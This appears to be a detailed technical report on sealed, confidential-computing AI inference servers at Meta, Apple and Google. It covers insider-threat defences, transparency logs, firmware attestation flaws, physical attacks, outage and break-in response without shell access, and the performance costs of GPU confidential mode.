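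Suppose a Meta engineer tries to add a remote login to the next release to read users' messages. Other engineers have to review the change, and Meta builds its images in restricted environments that record where each part came from. A reviewer would probably notice a new login service but might miss a subtle bug that lets the engineer in later. Review also fails if the engineer can alter the compiled program after reviewers have approved the source code.

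Hess and colleagues found that, before launch, Meta's engineers compiled the virtual machine's boot firmware by hand and kept it in an internal storage folder. One developer with access to the folder could have replaced the firmware with a version that skipped later checks, without a second approval or a lasting record. Meta now builds such components automatically from version-controlled source code or compares them with version-controlled digests. The reviewers also advised Meta to require two people from separate teams to publish a release, one to vouch for the changes and the other to confirm that the digest came from the official build.

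The company then signs the release. A signature proves only that someone with access to the signing key approved the software, so its value depends on who can use the key. Because Apple approves code for particular servers, an engineer who obtained a signed debugging build for a test machine could not simply copy it to a production machine.

Before Meta deploys a release, it archives a copy for researchers and sends the digest to Cloudflare, which adds it to the transparency log and returns a signature. Cloudflare doesn't inspect the software, so it would sign a release that contained a shell, but the log entry would leave evidence that someone else may find.

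If the engineer skips the log, WhatsApp will refuse the server, and an iPhone would likewise refuse a server running an unlogged Apple release. SecurityWeek reported that Apple has published the source code for both parts of its check. Thimble enforces the log on the device, and CloudAttestation validates the server's attestation.

Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and before launch WhatsApp accepted an entry from any of them. These included test logs that had few access controls and that nobody monitored, so a Meta engineer could have used one of them instead of the correct log. Hess and colleagues rated this a high-severity flaw. Meta fixed it by building a list of trusted logs, which it calls namespaces, into the app.

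Meta now lists 12 production namespaces, including separate ones for base images, application containers, models and system prompts. A phone accepts the front-end server's base image only if the proof comes from that server's own namespace. The separation also helps show which part of the system has changed, but if Meta changes a model or a system prompt, researchers see only a new digest.

The log itself has a weakness that Meta has not yet repaired. Cloudflare numbers and signs each entry, but nothing ties an entry to the one before it. Cloudflare could therefore show two researchers different versions of entry 500, and they would discover this only by comparing that entry. Hess and colleagues suggested calculating a running digest:

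new digest = hash(previous digest, new entry)

Any change to an old entry would then change every later digest, so two researchers with the same latest digest would know that they had the same full history. Meta replied that it could not rewrite the log without colluding with Cloudflare, and promised cryptographic verification in a future version. Its October 2026 paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party". Apple says that its own log is cryptographically tamper-proof and that nobody can remove a release from it without detection.

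### How long a bad release can stay hidden

Hess and colleagues describe Meta's standard as "eventual transparency", under which a release may contain malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. The harm the code can do before then depends on how soon outsiders can examine the software.

| Provider | What the log records | What outsiders can examine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
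| Apple | Digests of all code on the server | Complete software images, open to anyone | Within 90 days of logging, or sooner if a relevant update is available |
| Meta | Digests of code, models, prompts and revocation lists, and the identities of host processors | Code and the other items Meta calls auditable, open to eligible researchers | At release, or after an embargo if the release contains a confidential security fix |
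| Google | Digests of server programs | Only the digests, as of November 2025 | Before the programs serve traffic |

If Apple logged a release with a hidden shell on December 5, 2026, it could wait until March 5, 2027, to publish the image. iPhones would trust the release until then because they check that it is in the log, not that anyone has examined it. After publication, researchers might find the shell, and Apple could not erase the log entry. The risk of being caught is a strong deterrent for a company with a reputation to protect, but it might not deter a few colluding employees who need one week of access and plan to leave.

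Meta's delays, by contrast, come from security embargoes. A supplier such as AMD may tell Meta about a flaw before announcing it publicly, on condition that Meta keeps the fix confidential. Meta installs the fix as soon as possible but withholds the image, because an attacker could compare it with the previous one, find the flaw and use it against companies that had not yet patched. These embargoes typically last up to 90 days but can run longer.

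The embargo is reasonable, but an image containing an embargoed fix could process messages and expire before any outside researcher saw it. Phones stop accepting a base image three weeks after Cloudflare signs it, according to Hess and colleagues. If every weekly release contained such a fix, about 13 images could be awaiting publication at once. The reviewers advised Meta to commit to a maximum delay and, when an embargo made that impossible, to hire an independent reviewer to inspect the changes and report publicly. Meta's October 2026 paper gives typical delays but no firm limit.

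Google's digests show outsiders that a program has changed but not how. Borg Prime, the internal scheduler, decides which software may join the system, so the procedures that protect it must stop a lone engineer from adding unapproved software. Anderson and colleagues found that an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to tell whether a component had been compromised. Google has no deadline by which a bad release must become public, although it plans to let outside experts inspect its attestations.

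### Retiring old releases

An append-only log keeps every release, including those with known flaws. An engineer who cannot get a shell on a new release might start an old one and break in through a published flaw. Before launch, WhatsApp would have accepted such a release no matter how old it was.

Meta now gives each type of software an expiry period suited to how often it changes. Models expire after months because Meta updates them irregularly. With a new base image each week and a three-week lifetime, about three base images are acceptable at any time, and an operator who controls the host could choose the least secure one.

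For urgent cases, Meta uses its revocation list of withdrawn releases, which it renews every three hours with a signature that lasts 24.

If Meta revokes a flawed image just after issuing Monday's noon revocation list, the image first appears on the 3 p.m. list. But each server gets the list through its host, and a malicious host could keep supplying the noon list until its signature expires at noon on Tuesday, so the flawed image could remain usable for almost a day. If servers refresh their lists only daily, as another passage in Meta's paper describes, those with honest hosts may also lag.

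Shorter-lived signatures would narrow that gap but make the service more fragile. At present, seven lists in a row can fail to arrive before phones start rejecting every server. If signatures lasted only three hours, one missed list could stop the service.

Expiry also requires a reliable clock. A virtual machine normally gets the time from its host, and a compromised host could turn the clock back so that expired software appeared current. Meta's virtual machines instead fetch a signed time when they start and count forward with a processor timer that the host cannot influence. Each phone also sends its own time with its request. The front-end server uses the later of the two times when it checks the other servers involved, so a false early time from one source has no effect.

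### The software beneath the attestation

A server's attestation relies on firmware, the software built into hardware components. Firmware starts before the operating system or runs on a separate chip, so the operating system cannot reliably check it. On AMD's processors, firmware also measures the virtual machine and signs the result. If an attacker controls that firmware, a server running altered software can still pass attestation.

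| Layer | What it does | What an altered version could do | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security processor firmware | Measures the virtual machine and signs the attestation | Sign a false attestation | WhatsApp requires a minimum version |
| Processor microcode | Controls how the processor carries out instructions | Weaken the instructions that protect memory | WhatsApp requires a minimum version |
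| Graphics processor firmware | Starts and controls the graphics processor | Expose the prompts it is processing | The virtual machine accepts only versions that Meta deploys |
| Virtual machine boot code | Starts the operating system | Skip later checks | AMD's launch measurement includes it |
| Management controller | Restarts and reflashes the server remotely | Install altered firmware on the host | The virtual machine's measurement does not cover it |

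The hardware makers sign most of this firmware, so a Meta engineer cannot write and install a new version. The engineer may be able to install an old version with a known flaw, which is why WhatsApp contains minimum version numbers. These minimums do not protect against a dishonest employee at AMD, who could sign malicious firmware with a higher number. Meta lists this kind of attack among its threats but has to trust its suppliers to prevent it.

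Meta's rule for graphics processors is stricter. For some firmware, its virtual machine accepts only the versions that Meta uses in its data centers, so even a newer version from NVIDIA will fail the check. But this means Meta must build and log a new image before it can update that firmware, even for a security fix.

Raising a minimum firmware version also takes time, because Meta builds the minimums into WhatsApp. When AMD repairs a flaw, Meta has to release a new version of the app with a higher minimum, and a phone that has not installed it will still accept a server with the old firmware. A revocation list can reach the same phone within a day.

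Apple promised to publish unencrypted copies of the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's operating system for its original servers, which it had not done for any other platform.

### A version number from an untrustworthy source

Before launch, WhatsApp checked AMD's firmware version but read it from the wrong place. Hess and colleagues rated the mistake a high-severity flaw.

A phone receives the version number twice, once in the attestation report, where the firmware writes it, and once in AMD's certificate for the key that signs the report. That key is computed from the firmware's version numbers and a secret built into the chip, so it changes with every update. Firmware can calculate the keys for its own version and older versions, but not for newer ones.

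WhatsApp relied on the firmware version number in the attestation report. An attacker who had taken over an old, flawed version of the firmware could have made it report the latest version number. WhatsApp would have accepted that number and sent the user's messages to a machine the attacker could read. Trail of Bits later explained that the compromised firmware could not have forged the version number in AMD's certificate.

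To fix this, WhatsApp now compares four version numbers in the certificate with those in the report. They cover the security processor's bootloader, two other parts of its firmware, and the main processor's microcode. WhatsApp refuses the connection if the numbers do not match or fall below the app's minimum. Meta's servers make the same comparison before they send user data to one another.

### Two flaws disclosed in 2025

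In February 2025, Google's security researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD's server processors verified microcode signatures. Someone with administrator rights on a host could load microcode that AMD had never approved. This undermined confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to protect data from the host's administrators. AMD released new microcode and new security processor firmware. Because the attestation includes their version numbers, a client can refuse any machine that lacks the fix, provided the client reads those numbers from a source the firmware cannot alter.

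A month later, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the management controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker who could reach an affected controller over the network could bypass its login and take full control. The attacker could then restart the server, replace its firmware or damage it permanently. AMI issued a fix, but server makers had to adapt it to their products and customers had to install it. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

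Large cloud companies often write their own controller software, so the MegaRAC flaw may not have affected any of the AI services discussed here. But it gave outsiders the same powers that a controller's legitimate administrators have. If a provider bans SSH but leaves the controller unrestricted, those administrators can still access the server remotely, even when its main operating system is off.

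Encrypted memory should keep such an administrator from reading a confidential virtual machine directly, but altered host firmware could still help them search for side channels. This is one reason for Apple to include firmware in its ban on privileged access at Google's data centers.

### What a technician can still do

Whoever replaces failed memory and power supplies has physical access to the machine. AMD's and Intel's confidential computing features are meant mainly to stop software attacks. AMD's version also resists someone who passively copies the contents of memory, but Hess and colleagues warn that it doesn't stop every attacker who actively interferes with the memory, the power supply or the processor's clock.

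These attacks have become cheaper. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that records encrypted traffic using a device placed between the processor and its memory. They used it to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access and considerable skill, so a typical repair visit poses little threat. The threat is more serious when a technician works with an expert or a supplier has a server to itself for a week. In April 2026, Trail of Bits cited recent physical attacks on Intel and AMD platforms as a reason for providers to control which processors their clients trust.

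Each protected virtual machine has a temporary key for its connections to phones. Before launch, an attacker who stole one of these keys from Meta could have reused it and its attestation indefinitely on an ordinary computer. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in each attestation, so an old attestation no longer works for a new connection.

A fresh random number does not stop an attacker who has the processor's key for signing attestations, because the attacker can sign new ones. Researchers had extracted such keys from two older generations of AMD processors by disturbing the chips' power supply. For one of those generations, the attack also revealed the keys for future firmware versions, so no update could make an affected chip trustworthy again. Hess and colleagues found that some extracted keys were freely available online and that AMD was still issuing seven-year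 certificates for those chips. WhatsApp would have accepted these certificates, even though the chips had never belonged to Meta.

Meta now records the identity of each authorized processor in a Cloudflare log when the machine first joins the service, and watches for unexpected changes. This makes it harder to introduce a chip bought elsewhere, but it does not prove that a chip was sound when it joined. In August 2025, the reviewers considered the problem only partly resolved. They recommended locked enclosures, numbered seals that show tampering, and switches that cut the power and erase the machine's credentials if someone opens the case. They also wanted connection keys to expire within an hour and host credentials within a day.

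Apple built some of these protections into its own servers from the start. It takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple does not issue the certificate that iPhones require until these checks are complete. A technician could still attack a server after that, but would have to defeat the tamper switch first.

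Apple also assumes that some attacks will succeed and tries to prevent the attacker from choosing a victim. The device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, which the load balancer picks without information identifying the user. Suppose a service spreads requests at random over 10,000 machines, one of which a technician has compromised. A person who makes ten requests a day has about a 0.1% chance of reaching that machine on a given day and about a 31% chance over a year. The technician would see requests from random users, with no names attached unless the text contained them. This protects a particular politician or journalist fairly well, but it doesn't protect the people whose requests happen to reach the compromised machine.

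A stolen signing key could be worse than one compromised machine, because an attacker might use it on many fake servers. The attacker would also have to get those servers into the provider's network and direct traffic to them. An insider who manages the network could do this more easily than a technician, so a provider should avoid giving one person both jobs.

### Apple's hardware ledger

Apple cannot rely on its own chips or technicians in Google's data centers. Apple says it keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet. If a technician replaced a listed processor with one from elsewhere, the new processor should not match the ledger. If someone added the new processor to the ledger to hide the swap, the addition would remain on record.

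Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is a component whose signed statements other parts of the system accept without further proof. If an Intel processor were the only root, an attacker who extracted its attestation key could pass off a fake server as genuine. With a second root, the attacker would also need a matching statement from another company's hardware, such as Google's Titan chip. Apple has not published which roots of trust it uses for each component.

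InfoQ concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough to break the chain of verification. That seems right for forged attestations. It is also an improvement over Meta's design, in which the phone relies on AMD's signature to identify the processor. But a second signature cannot reveal a defect that both vendors missed, or a channel hidden in a chip before it left the factory. In either case, both roots of trust could correctly report that the expected chip was running the expected firmware.

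The ledger's reliability also depends on how carefully someone inspects each part before listing it. Apple's June announcement does not describe imaging, tamper switches or an outside observer for Google's machines. It also does not explain whether iPhones check the ledger themselves or rely on another system. Google could not quietly add an unlisted server if phones check the ledger, but if only Apple's internal systems check it, users are trusting the Apple staff who run those systems.

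## Responding to outages and intrusions without logging in

When staff can change a server only by shipping a signed and logged release, nobody can repair a broken one by hand. An engineer on call can still monitor aggregate metrics, take machines out of service, restart them and choose which release they run. These actions are enough to end many outages, but they work poorly for faults that depend on what a user typed. Investigators also have little to examine after a break-in.

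### From an alarm to a repair

Suppose replies from a fleet of 500 inference servers become slow one afternoon. The engineer starts with aggregate metrics. NVIDIA recommends collecting processor, memory, disk and network readings from the host, along with the mode and firmware of each graphics processor. From inside the virtual machine, it recommends collecting throughput, latency and application errors, without any content. Apple's staff evidently have some equivalent, since Apple's published code includes components named CloudMetrics and CloudRemoteDiagnostics, according to 9to5Mac's *Security Bite*. If all the slow replies come from 20 servers that received a new release an hour ago, the release is probably the cause. But without a shell, the engineer can't look inside a slow server to see which request it is stuck on.

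Totals are much less useful for detecting a server that replies promptly with a bad answer. Providers often learn about bad answers from complaints. Google's Detectr system uses Gemini models to group complaints from social media, support tickets and forums into likely outages. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues credit it in *AI in SRE* with reducing the effect of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Detectr uses what people choose to post or report, so it would work equally well for a service with servers that staff can't log in to.

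Next, the engineer withdraws the 20 suspect machines by having the load balancer send them no new requests. The remaining 480 each take on about 4% more traffic, which is harmless when traffic is light but could cause a second outage at a busy time. Google sends requests to withdraw machines through a control system that checks for spare capacity and limits how fast changes happen, whether the request comes from a person or an AI agent. A shell would be most useful at this point, because the engineer could examine a withdrawn machine without keeping users waiting, but on a sealed server the engineer can only query a diagnostic service like Meta's or send the machine made-up prompts.

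The third step is to restart the machines or roll them back to an earlier release. A restart clears a stuck queue or a slow memory leak, and a rollback removes a bad change. Meta replaces software by starting new virtual machines, moving new traffic to them and shutting down the old ones. But a rollback works only while phones still accept the older release. Meta's base images expire within weeks, so an engineer cannot roll back past a fault introduced several months ago and has to build a new image without the faulty change. With a shell, the engineer could have made a smaller repair, such as correcting one setting or stopping one process, and could have saved evidence before the restart erased it.

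Under NVIDIA's guidance, an operator with break-glass access may relaunch or replace the virtual machine, but receives no encryption keys and no interactive session that would bypass the protections. If the emergency repair changes any measured software, the machine cannot obtain its production keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. A hurried fix could therefore prolong the outage, but it would not expose users' data.

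If the fault returns, engineers try to reproduce it on a test machine that holds no user data, where they can use any debugger. Apple gives researchers a simulated server of this kind, which lets them modify and debug each release on a Mac. However, it has an adapted kernel, reaches the Mac's graphics processor through a virtual device and runs demonstration models, so a fault in the production model or the real graphics hardware might never appear there. Apple's own engineers presumably also have real servers to test on. Either way, engineers need synthetic prompts, which staff write or a program generates to resemble real ones, because they can't retrieve the actual prompt without a shell on the production machine.

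Finally, engineers ship a fix. If they still don't know the cause, they can ship a release with extra counters around the code they suspect and wait for the fault to recur. An engineer with a shell could add a counter to one running server in minutes and remove it the same day, but on a sealed server the change must first be reviewed, built and logged like any other release. Meta builds and publishes its application containers separately from its weekly base images, so a counter in the serving program may not have to wait for the next base image.

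### One failure in 100,000

Now suppose the same fleet is otherwise healthy, but one request in 100,000 ends in an internal error. The fleet handles 3.6 million requests an hour, so 36 fail each hour. An alarm set to sound at a 0.1% error rate would not go off at 0.001%. The affected users would probably just try again.

An engineer who notices the errors can sort them by machine, release, error code, prompt length and duration, all of which a strict structured log can include.

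| What the 36 failures have in common | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | A faulty component | Withdraw the machine |
| One release | A bug in that release | Roll it back |
| Prompts of 16,384 to 32,767 tokens | Code that handles long prompts | Test with long synthetic prompts |
| The same few minutes of each hour | A scheduled job or a burst of traffic | Move the job or add capacity |
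| Nothing in the log | Something the log leaves out | Add counters |

A single bad machine is easy to find. Each of the 500 servers handles about 7,200 requests an hour, so if one of them produces all 36 failures, its error rate is 0.5%, or 500 times the fleet's average.

A fault spread evenly over the fleet is harder to work on because engineers usually try a change on a few machines first, and each machine rarely fails. After a fleet-wide rollback, five minutes is enough to tell whether the change helped. The fault used to cause three failures in that time, so if it were still present, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. On one server, the fault occurs about once every 14 hours, and reaching the same confidence would take almost 42 hours.

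Suppose all the failures involve prompts in the 16,384–32,767 range, which account for 2% of requests. The engineer has narrowed the search from 3.6 million requests an hour to 72,000, of which one in 2,000 fails. If length is the only factor, a test machine that processes two long synthetic prompts a second has a 95% chance of reproducing the fault within 50 minutes. But the trigger might be a long prompt that also switches between Arabic and English in the middle of a table, in which case a test machine fed English essays could run for a year without failing.

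The engineer cannot tell from the log why a prompt failed, because the 11-bit record described earlier has only eight bits for the prompt's length and the time it took. The engineer knows that a long prompt failed and that nearly 72,000 others of similar length succeeded in the same hour. To learn more, the engineer has to guess a property, such as "contains Arabic script", add a yes-or-no field for it in a new release, and see whether the failures match. One such field reveals little about anyone, but a dozen together would begin to describe what individual people wrote, so reviewers would have good reason to refuse them.

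A program inside the trust boundary could help by counting the failed prompts that contain Arabic and adding noise before releasing the total. With ε = 1, a true count of 36 would come out between 33 and 39 about 95% of the time, which is precise enough. With ε = 0.1, that range would widen to 6 to 66, and the engineer would do better to wait for a full day's total of 864.

Sometimes a user can supply the missing prompt. WhatsApp can create a report on the phone that records what a person sent to Private Processing, the reply, the time and a request identifier. The user decides where to save it. Meta intends these reports for auditing, but someone whose request failed could also send one to customer support. The reports are off by default, so there may not be one for any of the 36 failures.

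### How restricted data slowed Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a difficult diagnosis of this kind in 2025. Some users began complaining about worse replies in early August, but their complaints looked much like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Engineers eventually found three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the model's output, and the third was a compiler error on Google's AI chips that affected how the model chose its next token. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. That share reached 16% in the worst hour, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)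 places on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the bug affected 0.18% of requests.

Anthropic announced on September 12 in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed a mitigation for each, about five weeks after the first complaints and roughly two weeks after the investigation began. According to a timeline by FAUN.dev, the last repair, to the routing on Bedrock, was complete on September 18.

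Anthropic acknowledged that its privacy practices had made the investigation harder. Its internal controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers had many complaints but few of the conversations that had caused them.

Anthropic does not estimate how much of the delay this caused, and its postmortem also gives other reasons. Anthropic's tests did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. The compiler error was especially hard to find, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The error also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so an engineer with a debugger and full access to the prompts could still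 have missed it.

The engineers isolated the compiler error in a small program, which they gave to the compiler's developers. The program returned correct results on ordinary processors and failed only on the AI chips. A provider that seals its production servers therefore needs test machines with the same chips, or it may be unable to reproduce such a fault.

Anthropic's servers were not sealed. Its engineers still had their debugging tools and could change settings in production, so the case shows only how restricting access to data slowed them down. Removing the tools too would presumably have slowed them further, but the companies with sealed services do not appear to have published a comparable account.

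In spring 2026, Anthropic had another month of complaints about quality. This time it could immediately rule out the servers that run the model as the cause, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and it traced the problem to three changes in its products. A provider with sealed servers could try to rule them out by sending every server the same test prompts throughout the day and comparing the replies.

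### Outages that access controls prolong or prevent

Strict access controls can also delay repairs that have nothing to do with user data. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) describes how Facebook, now called Meta, went offline for about six hours on October 4, 2021. A command meant to check the capacity of the company's internal network instead disconnected all its data centers. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

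Facebook's DNS servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centers and automatically disconnected from the internet. This made the sites unreachable and broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate. The separate network for emergency remote access was also down, so engineers had to go to the data centers in person. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had chosen equipment that is hard to modify even with physical access. According to Facebook (2021), activating the secure procedures that let people work on the machines took extra time.

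Facebook concluded in its account that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. It didn't estimate how much of the six-hour outage was due to the security measures, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgment.

Facebook's engineers had to repair particular routers in the 2021 outage, whereas a provider can replace a broken inference server with an identical one. But a sealed service depends more on the systems that approve and distribute releases. If an outage also takes down the build system or the connection to the transparency log, engineers may be unable to deploy a fix. A provider should keep those systems working when its main network fails, and practice using them. Facebook had long rehearsed the loss of entire data centers, and it credits those drills for bringing its services back without a second failure.

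Limits on direct access can also prevent outages. A Google project called Zero Touch Prod requires every production change to come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited emergency procedure, known as "break-glass". An engineer sends a risky command to a program called a safe proxy, which checks the engineer's permissions, waits for a colleague's approval if necessary, then runs and records the command. Google estimates that these rules could have prevented or lessened about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

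Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, give examples of the mistakes the project is meant to stop, such as an engineer trying to shut down an idle cluster but mistyping its name and shutting down a busy one. They calculate that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one is less than 1.4% for a team of 14 but more than 75% for 1,400 engineers. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a large company can't rely on everyone being careful.

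The 13% figure comes from classifying a sample of Google's outage reports and extrapolating to the rest. The slides apply it to outages "in scope" for the project but don't list the criteria, so the share of all Google's outages could be smaller. The estimate is also based on the number of outages rather than their duration, and it does not subtract any that the new rules might have prolonged.

The 13% figure is decent evidence for stopping people from changing production machines directly. It is much weaker evidence for removing debuggers, because reading a server's memory rarely causes an outage. Zero Touch Prod also lets engineers request temporary membership in a group with direct access if the safe proxy fails, an option that a sealed server lacks. The Facebook outage began with a command that software was supposed to check, so such checks will not stop every mistake.

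### Investigating a break-in

Restarting a server is often the right response to an outage, but after a break-in it can destroy evidence. Investigators would disconnect an ordinary server and copy its memory and disk before anyone restarted it. They could then search the copies for unfamiliar programs, altered files and signs of what the intruder took.

Investigators can get far less evidence from a sealed server than from one they can log in to. Meta's confidential virtual machines store no persistent data, and Meta reboots all of them regularly. On Apple's own servers, a full reboot makes any files left on the data volume unreadable. An administrator on Meta's host could copy a running virtual machine's memory only in encrypted form. After a restart, investigators have only the logs and metrics that the machine had already exported, plus whatever the host recorded.

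Frequent restarts limit the damage from an intrusion. In the example fleet, one server handles 172,800 requests a day. An intruder who stayed for 30 days could see more than five million requests, while a daily reboot would limit each break-in to one day's requests. But the rebooted machine still has the flaw that let the intruder in, so the intruder may return. The provider has to find that flaw without the evidence that the reboot erased.

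It is therefore better to take a suspect machine out of service but leave it running while staff collect what they can. Meta's diagnostic service could provide filtered crash reports and detailed system measurements. Staff could then restart the machine, search for the flaw in an identical image on a test machine, ship a fix and revoke the old image. They could not replay the request that let the intruder in, because nobody would have kept it. If a vulnerability weakens Private Processing's guarantees and no fix is available soon, Meta says it will consider switching off the service and the features that depend on it.

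The provider may also be unable to tell which users the break-in affected. After the Fireworks AI breach, Notion waited more than a month for the final dataset, even though transcripts existed. A sealed server keeps no transcripts, and systems like Apple's and Meta's hide who sent each request. The provider could announce that an intruder had access to one machine between two dates, but could not contact the people whose requests passed through it.

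If Meta published the identity of an affected processor, a WhatsApp user who had turned on the optional reports might be able to find out whether it had handled their data. Each report includes the attestation and certificates of the machines that handled the user's data, and AMD's certificates are specific to a single processor.

### What the remaining monitors can see

Meta watches for intruders mainly from outside the confidential virtual machine. It records new processes on the host, changes to the host's kernel modules, activity by attached hardware devices, network connections and SSH logins. Meta chose this approach to avoid needing additional security data from inside the virtual machine, because that data could accidentally include something sensitive.

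Host monitoring is well suited to catching a dishonest administrator, because someone who logs in to the host, loads a kernel module and attaches a new device would leave several records. It is much less likely to catch an intruder who enters through a malicious request and takes over the serving program, because everything that follows happens in memory the host cannot read. Meta warns that each virtual machine serves several people, so a break-in through one user's request could expose other users' messages.

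The intruder would still have to get the stolen text out of the machine. Meta's virtual machine has only a few controlled exits, but one of them carries replies to users. Because those replies are encrypted, the host cannot check whether one contains someone else's messages. A provider could compare the number of bytes leaving the machine with the reported number of generated tokens. That might reveal a large theft, but an intruder who controlled the serving program could falsify the token count or send the text out slowly.

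Apple's servers run a monitor called SecurityMonitorLite inside the boundary. According to 9to5Mac, it records when programs start and stop, how they interact with hardware drivers, and SSH logins and logouts. Apple's server image has no remote shell, so a single SSH login would be a clear sign of trouble. The monitor uses a standard macOS interface. Apple's *Endpoint Security* explains that this interface can notify a security program of an event or require its approval before the event proceeds. 9to5Mac describes the monitor recording events but not approving them. Apple has published the monitor's source code, so researchers can study what it monitors.

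The trust cache makes monitoring easier because Apple should know which programs to expect and roughly when they start. But an intruder who takes over an approved program and reads its memory does not need to start another program, and may produce no event for the monitor to record.

Attestation can also warn of an intrusion. NVIDIA recommends that companies send every attestation result and key request to their security monitoring system, with the machine's identity, the software version, the time and the reason for any failure. If an intruder altered the measured software and the machine restarted, it would fail attestation, and the record would show which machine to examine. An intruder who changed only the contents of memory would not trigger this warning, because a restart removes such changes.

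Ordinary crash totals may be the best early sign of an attack through malicious requests. Attempts to exploit a flaw often fail and crash the program, sometimes many times before one succeeds. On a dashboard, those crashes could look exactly like the rare fault above, with 36 unexplained failures an hour, all involving long prompts. An engineer who could read the prompts could probably tell a bug from an attack within minutes. If no one can read them, it is safer to have the security team investigate any new pattern of crashes, even if most turn out to be ordinary bugs.

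## Counting the operating costs and comparing supervised access

Companies that seal their AI servers usually remove operator access, encrypt the memory that holds users' data, and keep nothing once a reply is finished. Each restriction has its own costs, and a provider can adopt one without the others. Amazon removed logins from Mantle, but Bedrock can still store responses for later turns of a conversation. A company that rents a confidential virtual machine gets encrypted memory and can still log in over SSH. Anyone who treats the three restrictions as one may blame slow replies on the lack of shell access, even though removing it doesn't slow requests.

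### Engineering time and spare machines

Removing operator access mostly requires engineers' time. The internal framework Meta normally uses for structured logs is not open source, so Meta's engineers built a replacement for Private Processing from OpenTelemetry, a public toolkit. They also designed the remote diagnostic service to run without Meta's usual infrastructure. Application owners then have to keep reviewing their approved log patterns. The companies do not appear to have published how many engineers this work takes.

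Slower diagnosis also keeps servers out of service longer. Suppose five servers in a fleet of 500 develop a fault each day. If an engineer with a shell can return each one to service in four hours, an average of fewer than one is out at a time. If engineers without a shell need two days to reproduce each fault elsewhere, ten are out at a time, and the provider needs about 2% more machines. The provider can avoid most of that expense by restarting servers without finding the cause, but then the fault may return.

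Confidential mode limits some diagnostic tools even for an engineer with a shell inside the confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that, in this mode, NVIDIA's tracing software stops recording the graphics processor's work and NVIDIA's event timers can return negative times. NVIDIA restricts both to prevent leaks.

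### What confidential mode does to speed

The second cost comes more from encrypting the links between processors than from encrypting memory. Once a prompt reaches the graphics processor, the arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Delays occur when data or commands travel between the main processor and a graphics processor, or between two graphics processors.

To run a model, the main processor sends the graphics processor a stream of commands. On a B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell graphics processor, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. When vLLM served eight requests at once with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, it sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens. The extra 12 microseconds per command should therefore add about 2.2 milliseconds per round. The measured time per round rose by 2.28 milliseconds,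 from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third.

Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, replaying the whole sequence cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Larger batches also help, because each round does more work for the same delay.

Another avoidable delay follows each token, when the main processor copies the token back from the GPU. The processor normally prepares the next round during the copy. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that in confidential mode the copy can block this work. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a provider that runs all its models in confidential mode. Some serving programs now give the copy to a separate worker so that the main scheduler can continue. With this and related changes,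 a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 typically lost about 1% of its throughput in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and 6.5% in the worst case.

Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between graphics processors. The slowdown matters most when many processors share one model and replies are short, because the heaviest traffic on the critical path occurs while the model reads the prompt. A longer reply spreads that delay over more work. Using fewer processors also reduces the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost 3% of its performance on eight B200s but 1.5% on four. The four still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

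Results for the H100, from the older Hopper generation, also vary with the workload. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found a modest performance loss that shrank as batches and prompts grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss because the server kept swapping models in and out, and each swap sent a whole model across the encrypted link.

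*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested steady traffic to one model at a time. It reports throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the lower throughput in confidential mode. As percentages of normal-mode throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. Only two of the 14 settings in its results reach that level, and the average loss is 3.9%.

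| Measured by | Graphics processors | Model and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
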